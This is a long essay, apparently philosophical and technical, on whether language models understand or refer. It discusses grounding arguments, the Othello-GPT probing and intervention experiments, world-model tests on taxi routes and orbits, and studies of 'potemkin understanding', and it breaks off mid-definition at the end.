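People learn the concepts, the words, the mappings and the probabilities. According to Nissani, a model receives the words from its developers and learns only the probabilities. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Two communities could live in such different worlds that they share no concepts. One might consist of people and the other of intelligent ants.
2. Both could have N concepts, and therefore N words.
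3. The probabilities in their two languages could be almost exactly the same.
4. Words are arbitrary, so the ants could use the same words as the people.

A model trained on the people's texts would then learn the same things as one trained on the ants' texts. Nissani concludes that the model would have no basis for matching a word to a human concept rather than an ant concept, and that its words are therefore detached from both.

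A very small language shows how this might happen. A diary that only alternates "zib" and "zob" could record days and nights or high and low tides. But a longer diary is harder to read both ways. Once the writer mentions owls, sunburn and streetlights, a diary about tides could match it only if its own words fit together in all the same ways.

The third step therefore needs more support than the principle Nissani offers, "what exists, is possible". One language having certain probabilities doesn't show that a language with entirely different concepts could have the same probabilities. Nissani also suggests an Amazonian Waorani and an Alaskan Inuit as a possible pair, but they surely share concepts such as hunger, rain and mother.

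Evidence from actual languages also points the other way. The dictionary-building programs that Søgaard cites needed no translated examples, like the translation programs that Bender and Koller discussed. They matched words by lining up the arrangements learned from each language. This method would hardly work if similar arrangements often went with unrelated concepts.

Nissani's conclusion doesn't follow even if the argument only needs the story to be possible, however improbable. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that seems just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, speakers on the two planets would have said all the same things about "water". Externalists hold that the word nevertheless referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each community had been calling "water". In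 Nissani's story, the model learned from the people's texts and not the ants', so an externalist would say its words refer to what the people were talking about.

The argument also assumes that models don't learn concepts, which Piantadosi and Hill dispute. At most, the argument shows that word statistics might not be enough to determine which world a model's texts came from. That is a problem for anyone who thinks the pattern of words alone determines what they refer to, but not for Mandelkern and Linzen. Giving the model a few captioned photographs would probably settle whether its texts were about people or ants.

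### The dispute without "refer"

Now bar "refer", "grounded" and "about", along with "represent", "stand for" and "meaning". The parties should be able to agree on most of the following facts:

| | Model trained only to predict text | Chatbot also trained on feedback | Model also trained to control a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal history | People who had dealt with things wrote the text | The same, plus judgments by people or programs | The same, plus camera images and records of movements |
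| Feedback | Whether it predicted the next token | Also whether its answer was accurate, helpful or well liked | Also whether its movements matched successful ones or achieved the goal |
| Picking out objects | Only by describing them | Only by describing them, unless it accepts images | Can often pick up the object that someone names |
| Being wrong | Predicts the wrong token, or writes something readers call false | Also gives answers of a kind that training discouraged | Also picks up the wrong object |

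Mandelkern and Linzen disagree with a skeptic who says that a model's words can't refer because the model has never encountered anything. The subscript gambit replaces "refer" with two terms. A word refers₁ to a thing if its use goes back to that thing through a community of speakers, and it refers₂ if its user can also pick the thing out. Luke's "Peano" refers₁ to Peano but doesn't refer₂, since Luke couldn't find Peano in a row of portraits. The same is true of "Peano" when a text-trained model uses it. If the skeptic agrees, the two sides disagree only about which relation should be called "reference".

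They may still disagree about whether a model follows its community as Luke does. If botanists announced that the famous beeches in a park were really hornbeams, Luke would start calling them hornbeams. Søgaard reports that the philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks a system must defer to experts in this way to share people's concepts, and that chatbots can do so. Søgaard thinks that other language models also defer in this way. One could test this by giving a model the announcement and asking about the trees. But the test wouldn't satisfy a skeptic who thinks that deferring takes a genuine intention, and the dispute would then be about the word "intention".

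Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts nearly all of Coelho Mollo and Millière's facts but rejects their conclusion. Cojocariu agrees that a chain of causes runs from fires, through people's writing, to a model's internal states, and that training selects some states over others. But a frog's fly detector responds to the fly in front of it and stops when the fly leaves, while a text-trained model's states depend on what people wrote.

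To show why this matters, Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air, and stops only once their own writing is in its training data. This claim about what models do contains none of the barred words, but it is too strong, because a current chatbot can use information it receives during a conversation. If the settlers tell it they are on Mars, it can work out that going outside without a suit would kill them.

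A model without sensors would still have no information about a dust storm until someone mentioned it. The same is true of a scientist on Earth who reads the settlers' letters, yet her word "storm" refers to their storms. The Mars example therefore shows that a text-trained model receives information late and secondhand, which Coelho Mollo and Millière already accept.

Cojocariu denies grounding mainly for a different reason, seeing it as a "phenomenological achievement of organisms" built up through experiences that matter to the creature having them. On this view, no test carried out in language could detect it. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly don't claim that models understand anything, and they deny that having states with content requires consciousness. The two sides could therefore agree that chatbots have states selected for tracking the world, and that these states don't give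 them experiences. Their dispute over whether having such states counts as "grounding" is almost entirely verbal.

**Correctness conditions.** Coelho Mollo and Millière could object that the last row of the table leaves out what they care about most, which is whether a state can be mistaken. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they can't be mistaken about it. A state can be mistaken only if there is something it is supposed to do, and counting how often readers call a model's sentences false can't show whether there is.

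Even without the word "understand", part of this objection remains as a disagreement about internal representation. Suppose a model writes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The internal state it uses for the tower's location may be one that normally leads it to answer "Rome", or one that normally leads it to answer "Paris", with something going wrong later. Researchers could distinguish these faults by altering the state and watching the output. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content should explain error and help predict the results of such interventions.

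But the history of selection doesn't help with those predictions. Coelho Mollo and Millière show this with an example they call Swamp LLM. Developers set an untrained model's weights at random, and the weights happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the untrained model isn't grounded, and that there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others incorrect.

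But the two models would give the same answers with the same probabilities and respond in the same way to any intervention. Someone who thought that both were grounded, or that neither was, could agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière about everything either model would do. They would disagree only about whether an output of the untrained model can be mistaken. That looks like a dispute over the word "mistaken", unless being about something is a bedrock concept. A commenter on the blog post takes this kind of view, arguing that no causal description could capture what it is for a state to be about something.

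### Which of Søgaard's positions differ in fact

Søgaard sorts the literature into five positions, and places Bender and Koller in the first of them:

1. Language models have only syntax, meaning patterns in which words follow which.
2. They have inferential semantics but not referential semantics. (Piantadosi and Hill)
3. They also have referential semantics, because the arrangement of their internal states resembles the arrangement of things in the world. (Søgaard's earlier work)
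4. They have referential semantics because their training text connects them with a community of speakers. (Mandelkern and Linzen)
5. Only chatbots trained on human feedback have it. (Coelho Mollo and Millière, who don't quite fit, since they think that predicting text may be enough in limited domains)

Søgaard defends a sixth view, that reference depends on both the internal arrangement and the outside history. On this view, color words get their reference mainly from the arrangement, and proper names mainly from the history.

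Søgaard also proposes tests for choosing between these positions. Some of the tests concern facts about models, but in each case the two sides could agree on the facts and go on disagreeing about a label:

| Dispute | Question of fact | What remains once it is answered |
|---|---|---|
| Only syntax, or inferential semantics | Do models draw correct inferences that they haven't memorized? Yes. | Whether to call this "semantics" |
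| Inferential semantics only, or reference through arrangement | Can researchers match a model's arrangement of words with another language or with images, using few or no examples? Often, yes. | Whether such a match is "reference" |
| Reference through arrangement, or through history | None that either side needs to deny | Which of the two deserves the name "reference" |
| All language models, or only chatbots | Did feedback create or strengthen states that track the world? Schüle doubts that it changed much. | Whether identical models with different histories differ in "reference" |

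Søgaard suspects that people who credit models with only syntax largely agree with people who credit them with inferential semantics. This seems right, since the first group can accept that a model is able to infer from "She bought a car" that she bought a vehicle.

The choice between arrangement and history is less obviously a dispute about words. Søgaard imagines two models that learned from the same text and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the word "slams", while the other has only associated "Benny" with doors. Their training text gives them the same links to the community, so Søgaard objects that an externalist has no reason to say that one understands the sentence better. But an externalist can accept that the first model will do better when somebody else slams something. Mandelkern and Linzen say that a speaker can be totally incompetent on a subject and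 still refer to it, so their view allows the models to differ in competence.

Søgaard's objection to the chatbots-only view resembles the Swamp LLM. Suppose a model is already so good that training on feedback leaves every weight unchanged. People then copy the files from before and after this training and share them online. On the chatbots-only view, some of these identical files have referential semantics and others don't, which Søgaard calls absurd.

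Two identical models could differ in whether their words refer to things because the models have different histories. Similarly, two banknotes can be physically identical, yet one is counterfeit because of where it came from. Both notes would still burn the same way. If "refers" works like "genuine", it describes where a model came from and can't be used to predict what the model will do.

### Images, robots and tools

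A model that accepts images can identify whether the tree in a photograph is a beech, which many English speakers can't do. This ability clearly counts as referential competence by Millière and Buckner's standard.

Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They consider CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, a poor candidate because its training rewarded only the matching, but they think a chatbot that has never processed an image can qualify. Millière co-wrote both papers, and they don't contradict each other. CLIP can recognize a chair, and the chatbot may have states selected for accuracy about chairs, but calling both "referential" is confusing.

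Coelho Mollo and Millière treat robots in the same way. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller moves the robot. They say the robot adds nothing to the model's grounding, because the developers didn't train the model on whether the steps worked. Their blog post takes a different view of newer vision-language-action models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects what the system sees with which actions succeed.

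Lack of contact with the world is a weaker reason to deny that these systems' words refer to things. If someone moves the cup, the camera image changes and so does the robot's movement. Cojocariu would still say that the system isn't grounded, because a camera supplies data without the series of encounters, with something at stake, through which an animal learns. That objection no longer depends on the model having learned from text.

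A software agent may combine a language model with a search tool, a memory and a program that runs code. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the model, to a planning module or to the whole loop. Without the word "content", one can ask which part needs fixing when the agent deletes the wrong file. If the search tool returned the wrong location for the file, retraining the language model won't fix the error.

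## Othello-GPT: whether a model tracks the situation it describes

Researchers can alter a language model's internal state while it is running and see what happens to the output. In the best-known early experiment of this kind, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), the model was Othello-GPT, a small network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello and no English text. Othello-GPT is now often cited as a counterexample to the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots".

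In their 2021 paper on stochastic parrots, Bender and her colleagues claimed that a language model strings words together by probability and that it does so without reference to meaning. Li and colleagues describe a common suspicion among critics that good performance might come from memorizing "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process that produced the text. The argument has continued beyond the models that started it, and *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still calls it central to the field.

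To test the dispute, bar "understand", "world model" and "mere statistics". The last two cause as much trouble as the first. Everything a language model learns comes from statistics of some sort, so the word "statistics" doesn't tell anyone what the model lacks. "World model" can mean anything from a rough list of where things are to a complete set of physical laws. Without these words, two questions remain:

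1. Is there a state inside the model that varies with the situation the text describes?
2. If someone changes that state, does the output change to fit the new situation?

Li and colleagues answered yes to both questions for Othello-GPT. Someone who thinks that a model contains only correlations among words should expect both answers to be no.

### Why they chose Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are filled at the start. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's color, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc may change color several times in a game. The move list records only where each player put a disc, such as "C4", but you need to know the discs' current colors to tell which moves are legal.

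Li and colleagues generated 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move. They didn't give it the rules or any information about a board. "B4" and "C4" are neighboring squares, but the network started with them as two unrelated tokens out of 60.

After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't memorized games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

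Legal moves are only weak evidence that a model tracks the board, however. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picked columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are hardly ever full. Legal moves are harder to guess in Othello, but one still has to look inside the network to find out how it avoids illegal ones.

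### Probing: reading the board

As Othello-GPT processes a game, each layer produces 512 numbers for each move, called activations. Li and colleagues looked for the board in these numbers with a probe, a small classifier that they trained separately:

1. They ran Othello-GPT on part of a game and copied the activations at one layer after the latest move.
2. They used an ordinary program to work out from the moves whether each square was black, white or empty.
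3. They trained the probe to predict the contents of each square from the activations.
4. They tested it on examples they had held back.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the list of activations x by a table of learned weights W, which gives a score for each of the three answers, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

This probe got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer of Othello-GPT, not much better than the roughly 27% it got wrong when Li and colleagues attached it to an untrained network. They then tried a slightly more complex probe, with an extra layer. It got only 1.7% of squares wrong at Othello-GPT's seventh layer, but still got about 26% wrong on the untrained network.

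The comparison with the untrained network matters because a probe is itself a small trained model, and a powerful enough one might work out the board from the moves without any help from Othello-GPT. Since the probe failed on the untrained network, its success on the trained one must have depended mostly on what Othello-GPT had learned.

### Intervention: changing the board

The probe shows that information about the board is present, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. A mechanic can tell from the heat of an engine how hard it has been working, but heating the engine won't make the car go faster. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations:

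1. They gave Othello-GPT part of a game and recorded its predictions.
2. They picked one square, for instance one with a white disc, and chose a new state for it, such as black.
3. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read the square as black.
4. They did the same at each later layer, because otherwise information about the original board would have leaked back in.
5. They compared the new predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

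Each small step follows the formula

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step.

If a position had ten legal moves after the change, Li and colleagues took the ten moves the network rated most likely and counted how many were illegal and how many legal ones were missing. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's predictions from before the change. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

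The impossible boards are the most persuasive part of the experiment because none of the network's 20 million training games contained one, so it could not have been recalling what usually follows such a position. For Othello-GPT, the answer to both questions is yes, and the network learned more than correlations among moves.

Bender wouldn't have to give up her position, though. The move list completely determines the board, as the program in the second step of the probing procedure shows. A network that computes the board has learned a hidden pattern in its text but hasn't connected that text to wooden boards or plastic discs. The experiment therefore counts against the parrots paper's first claim, about how a model puts sequences together, but not against its second, about grounding.

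### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that Othello-GPT represents the board in a simple linear form. A year earlier, Li and colleagues, including Wattenberg, had concluded that it did not. Nanda and colleagues kept the same network but labeled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

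A linear probe correctly classified about 75% of squares at best with the old labels, and about 99.6% with "mine", "yours" and "empty". The new labels make sense in hindsight, because the rules are the same for both colors and a player only needs to know whose disc is whose.

Changing the board also became much easier. Each label corresponds to a direction in activation space, so Nanda and colleagues could turn an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding a single vector at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

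The result has since held up in networks bigger than Othello-GPT, which is tiny compared with the models people use. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report matching the models' internal states to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labeled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

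### A collection of local rules

If Othello-GPT works out the board and then uses it to find legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that it usually does in the first half of a game, but from about the 30th move on, the moves often appear first. Changing the board in these late positions still changed the predictions, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the network was still using the board. It seems to have had a shortcut as well, perhaps because most of the few remaining squares are legal moves anyway.

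Other researchers looked for the shortcuts. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that many of the network's neurons follow explicit rules, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Some respond to a particular pattern of discs that makes a particular move legal, and interventions confirmed that the network relied on these neurons to predict those moves. The 2025 paper uses decision trees to search for more such neurons. Each tree is used to predict when a neuron will be active, based on the answers to up to four simple questions about the board.

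*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites this kind of finding as evidence that Othello-GPT relies on "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) instead presents Othello-GPT as having learned an internal model of the rules and the board.

Much of the conflict between these conclusions disappears once the term "world model" is barred. Both sides can accept that the network arrives at a nearly correct board through many small rules and uses that board to choose moves. How it computes the board would still matter if it met a position that none of the rules covered. That is a question about generalization, which the street-map experiment partly tested.

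### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

In the same 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions, each beginning with a starting point and a destination. They trained one model on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random wandering. They never gave the models the map, which has 4,580 intersections.

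All three models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places it hadn't seen together.

Vafa and colleagues then asked whether the models treated a place as the same place however they got there. Suppose two drivers reach the same corner by different routes and are heading for the same destination. Any route open to one is open to the other. In the compression test, a model passes if it allows the same continuations after both routes. The distinction test uses drivers who are in different situations, and measures how many of the differences in what they can do next the model picks up. Vafa and colleagues also gave both tests to Othello-GPT and to a version that Li and colleagues had trained on real tournament games. The table combines their scores with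 the earlier probing results:

| Training data | Next turn or move is legal | Probe reads the state correctly | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest routes | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Taxi: shortest routes with traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Taxi: random wandering | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |
| Othello: random games | 99.99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
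| Othello: tournament games | 95% | 91% | 0% | 27% |

A probe could therefore read the driver's position from the first model more than 90% of the time, even though the model usually allowed different continuations from the same place.

Vafa and colleagues drew maps from the models' routes to see what street layout they implied. Even the model trained on random wandering produced streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A few random mistakes would not explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the map stayed much closer to the real one.

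The incoherence also made the first model bad at handling detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% of turns replaced, it fell to about 8%. The model trained on random wandering still produced valid routes 74% of the time with 75% of turns replaced.

Two things make me-too conclusions from this table risky. One is that the compression test is strict. A pair of routes fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations contains a turn that gets more than a 1% probability after one route and less than 1% after the other. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the line to 0.01%, the score of the model trained on random wandering rose to 79%, and it still caught 97% of the differences. (At one in a million, it passed nearly every compression test but caught only 11% of the differences.)

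The other is the amount of data. Vafa and colleagues point out that models trained on random data recovered more structure than those trained on realistic data. But Li and colleagues trained on only about 112,000 tournament games, compared with 20 million random ones, and the random taxi routes outnumbered the shortest ones by about 30 to 1. Random games probably help, since they include odd positions that good players avoid, but these comparisons don't separate this benefit from the effect of having more examples.

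### Orbits without gravity

The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model uses what it has learned when it faces a new task. Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the orbits with a law of gravity that also applies to other things. The researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best matched its answers. The true law is

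F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best match to the model's answers was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which leaves out the distance altogether. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all of them nonsense. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

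Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each one a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at 10 of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. The masses don't change within a solar system, so anyone who guessed that the numbers were gravitational forces could have worked out the other forces from a single example. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. But the test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old.

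*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found a more mundane explanation for the main result. The orbit model didn't even have a good map of space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the model began training with nothing to indicate that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it couldn't have computed distances, let alone forces.

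Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave their model coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise to its training examples so that small errors wouldn't build up, and limited how many past positions it could use. The model fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when it had a long history of positions, but when it had only the most recent ones, its internal states contained the forces, as in Newton's theory.

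So the same kind of network can learn Kepler's physics, Newton's physics or no usable physics at all. Liu and colleagues knew which law they hoped to find, and they used idealized orbits. Still, their results make it hard to read the 2025 failure as a limit on what models can learn by predicting sequences. They also show that "it has a world model" is a vague claim, since a model that fits ellipses has captured something true about planets but would still get the forces wrong.

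The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello, with mixed results. They gave each board an arbitrary label, trained a network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move orders that led to the same board. A network already trained on Othello did no better than one without that training. When they trained both to predict which color had more discs, the Othello-trained network was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Perhaps the Othello-trained network could use information about individual squares but didn't treat the whole board as a unit.

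### Inside larger models

Probing a chatbot is harder than probing Othello-GPT because nobody can write down the complete situation behind an ordinary conversation the way they can write down an Othello board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, reviews the findings so far. Much of this work uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. Researchers then check which texts activate each feature.

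In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2025, Tarng and colleagues described a feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, the colon in ":)" and code that draws eyes. Two other papers from 2025 report features that track whether a model is likely to be able to answer a question.

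This is strong evidence that these models contain more than counts of which words follow which, but weaker evidence that they track situations. After the intervention on Othello-GPT, its moves fitted the altered board almost exactly. But Claude's answer about being a bridge didn't fit any situation, so it shows only that the feature has a powerful effect. Beckmann and Queloz also note that researchers still argue about whether sparse autoencoders find the features a model really uses, since some of those they find may be artifacts of the method.

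A closer equivalent of the Othello board is a story in which people move things around. If someone takes a key out of a box that held nothing else, a reader knows that the box is empty even if the story doesn't say so. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) summarizes mixed evidence on whether language models track such changes. A 2021 study seemed to find the state of such objects inside language models, but later work showed that most of its accuracy came from trivial cases. In 2024, Prakash and colleagues identified the circuits that models use to track objects, but only in a version of the task where nothing moves.

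Drożdż and Heilbron tested behavior by writing short stories in which up to four objects change places and asking where one of them ended up. The 48 people in the study had limited time to read, and when they answered in their own words, their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the hardest they were given. Two models with about 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) stayed close to perfect throughout. A model with only 410 million parameters matched people, and using made-up words for the objects made little difference.

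But a language model can look back at the whole story when asked a question, while a person has to remember it, so the model might find the last sentence that mentions the object without having kept track of anything along the way. To test this, someone would have to change the model's internal representation of the object's location, as Li and colleagues did with the color of a disc, and check whether every later answer agreed with the change.

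### From a yes-or-no question to three matters of degree

Without the barred words, the original quarrel turns into questions about how coherent a model's states are, how far they carry over to new tasks, and how much the output depends on them. The answers differ from one model to the next:

| | Is the state coherent? | Does it carry over? | Does changing it change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
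| Othello-GPT (random games) | Nearly perfect, but less accurate late in the game | To some new tasks | Yes, and the moves fit the new board |
| Taxi model (shortest routes) | The position is readable, but the same place is treated differently after different routes | Fails after a few detours | Not tested |
| Orbit model | Rough positions only | Fails on forces | Not tested |
| Claude 3 Sonnet's bridge feature | Strongest only for the right bridge | Across languages and pictures | Yes, but crudely |

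Tests of a single model can also give different answers at different times. Beckmann and Queloz describe networks that appear to only memorize for a long stretch of training, then suddenly begin to succeed on new examples while becoming simpler inside. They argue that large models use memorized text, rough rules and more general mechanisms side by side. If so, someone who finds a memorized answer and someone who finds an elegant circuit can both be right about the same model.

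The dispute over surface statistics was therefore a substantive one about internal representation. Experiments have settled it for Othello-GPT. They have also ruled out the most extreme skeptical view of large models, but the rest of the dispute about those models has to be settled one ability at a time.

### Does "representation" need barring too?

Nearly everyone who writes about these experiments says that a model "represents" the board or the bridge, and that word could easily restart the argument over "understand". Beckmann and Queloz give the skeptic's objection that any system that predicts well will have internal states corresponding to whatever produced its data, and that corresponding to a bridge isn't the same as being about one.

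Yetman (2025) and Williams (2026) set a stricter standard, requiring that an internal state help cause the model's behavior and that the model use it in a way that explains the model's success. Others add Coelho Mollo and Millière's condition that the state have the function of tracking what it represents. Vafa and colleagues object that if several different descriptions of the situation can be read from the same activations, a probe can't show which of them the model is using.

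If we also remove "represent", "encode", "stand for" and "about", we can still ask how accurately a probe reads the board, whether changing the activations changes the moves, and whether training strengthened those activations because they improved the predictions. Vafa's objection can also be stated without these words, since it concerns which internal state produces the model's predictions, and interventions can answer that. If two people agree on all of this and still argue over whether Othello-GPT "represents" the board, they are probably arguing about the word, unless being about something is a basic concept that can't be explained in other terms.

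Nanda and colleagues offer a good test case, a hypothetical network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One person says that the neuron represents the distance indirectly, and another says that it directly represents the squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's formula uses. Both would predict the same forces, and the same change in those forces if somebody doubled the neuron's value.

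## Failed concepts and proved theorems: how far the ability extends

Most people who deny that a language model understands something are judging from a mistake that they think nobody who understood could make, without having looked at the model's activations. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) collects mistakes of this kind. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked for text that followed the scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and when asked about those words, it said they didn't rhyme.

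Less than a year later, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 geometry conjecture. Two months after that, the AI system Claude Fable found a counterexample to a famous conjecture in algebra. Both the rhymes and the mathematics are relevant to generalization, because in each case people want to know what else a system can do, given what it has done. They can ask this without citing the rhymes as evidence against understanding or the mathematics as evidence for it.

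### Why an exam works on people

An exam contains only a few dozen of the countless possible questions about a subject. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that this works because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, rather than five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question about the definition exposes the mistake.

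To make this precise, let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as definitions of a haiku and poems that might be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct interpretation. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a person might have. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S such that, for any f in F_h:

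if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

So a person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the concept right. But this holds only for interpretations a person could have. If a model can interpret the concept in a way no person would, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions about it wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the legend of Potemkin's fake villages.

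The argument can be stated without the word "understanding". A correct definition predicts correct use in people, but it may not in models. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that ordinary statistics still apply, so a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same exam. They doubt that its score predicts much about how it would do on questions of a different kind.

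### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each one, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they gave it three kinds of task:

1. **Classification.** Decide whether an example fits the concept, for instance whether two words form a slant rhyme.
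2. **Generation.** Produce an example that meets certain conditions, such as a game with a given number of players in which one of them has a strictly dominant strategy.
3. **Editing.** Change an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The "potemkin rate" is the share of these questions that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so for that task the researchers doubled the error rate, which makes a rate of 1 equivalent to guessing. The table shows the averages for the seven models with the doubling undone:

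| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The models differed a good deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 23% of the generation tasks wrong, and Qwen2-VL got 62% wrong.

A model could fail these tasks because it had a mistaken but consistent notion of the concept, like the student with the 5-8-5 haikus. To check, the researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2% of the time. In a further test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. About 31% of the grades were inconsistent with the model's own answers. One Claude model correctly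 worked out that two people were third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. That may be right, but answers alone can't show it, and someone would have to intervene on the models' internal states to find out.

### What the study leaves open

The most important criticism, made in the LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues describe GPT-4o's combination of answers about rhyme as "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". They give examples of errors that they think no one who had the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people who can define a concept misapply it, as students who memorize definitions for an exam might. The post's author still doubts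 that people would be wrong 20 to 30% of the time, and takes the study as some evidence that models generalize badly.

The author also complains that the doubling inflates the results, and prints a table with every rate cut in half. Halving them all goes too far, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rates in their main results. The standard errors they report fit this reading. The models did get about 40% of the generation and editing tasks wrong.

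One could also object that a single definition is too easy a test, even for people. A teacher might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before believing the student has learned it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated a stricter test that also required several correct classifications. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions.

The study's age is a bigger problem. It tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the models of 2026. Newer models probably make far fewer of these mistakes, but this is worth checking because the original results were mixed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, contradicted itself about its own examples less often than the older DeepSeek-V3 but did worse when grading its own answers. The two tests used different questions, which may explain the difference. All of the study's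 data are public, so repeating it would take little effort.

### A passing grade and a human pattern of mistakes

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define the word by performance alone. They think that arguments about what models lack tend to be bare assertions, and give this example: "You assert that a world model is needed; I assert not". They start from the observation that people always understand some particular subject, which they call a scope. A scope is a set of questions Q, along with a probability distribution for how often each question comes up. A scoring function S gives each answer a mark from 0 to 1, and an answer that gets 0 is "ridiculous". A system that answers a question q with ans(q) understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

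average of S(q, ans(q)) ≥ PG

probability that S(q, ans(q)) = 0 ≤ RID

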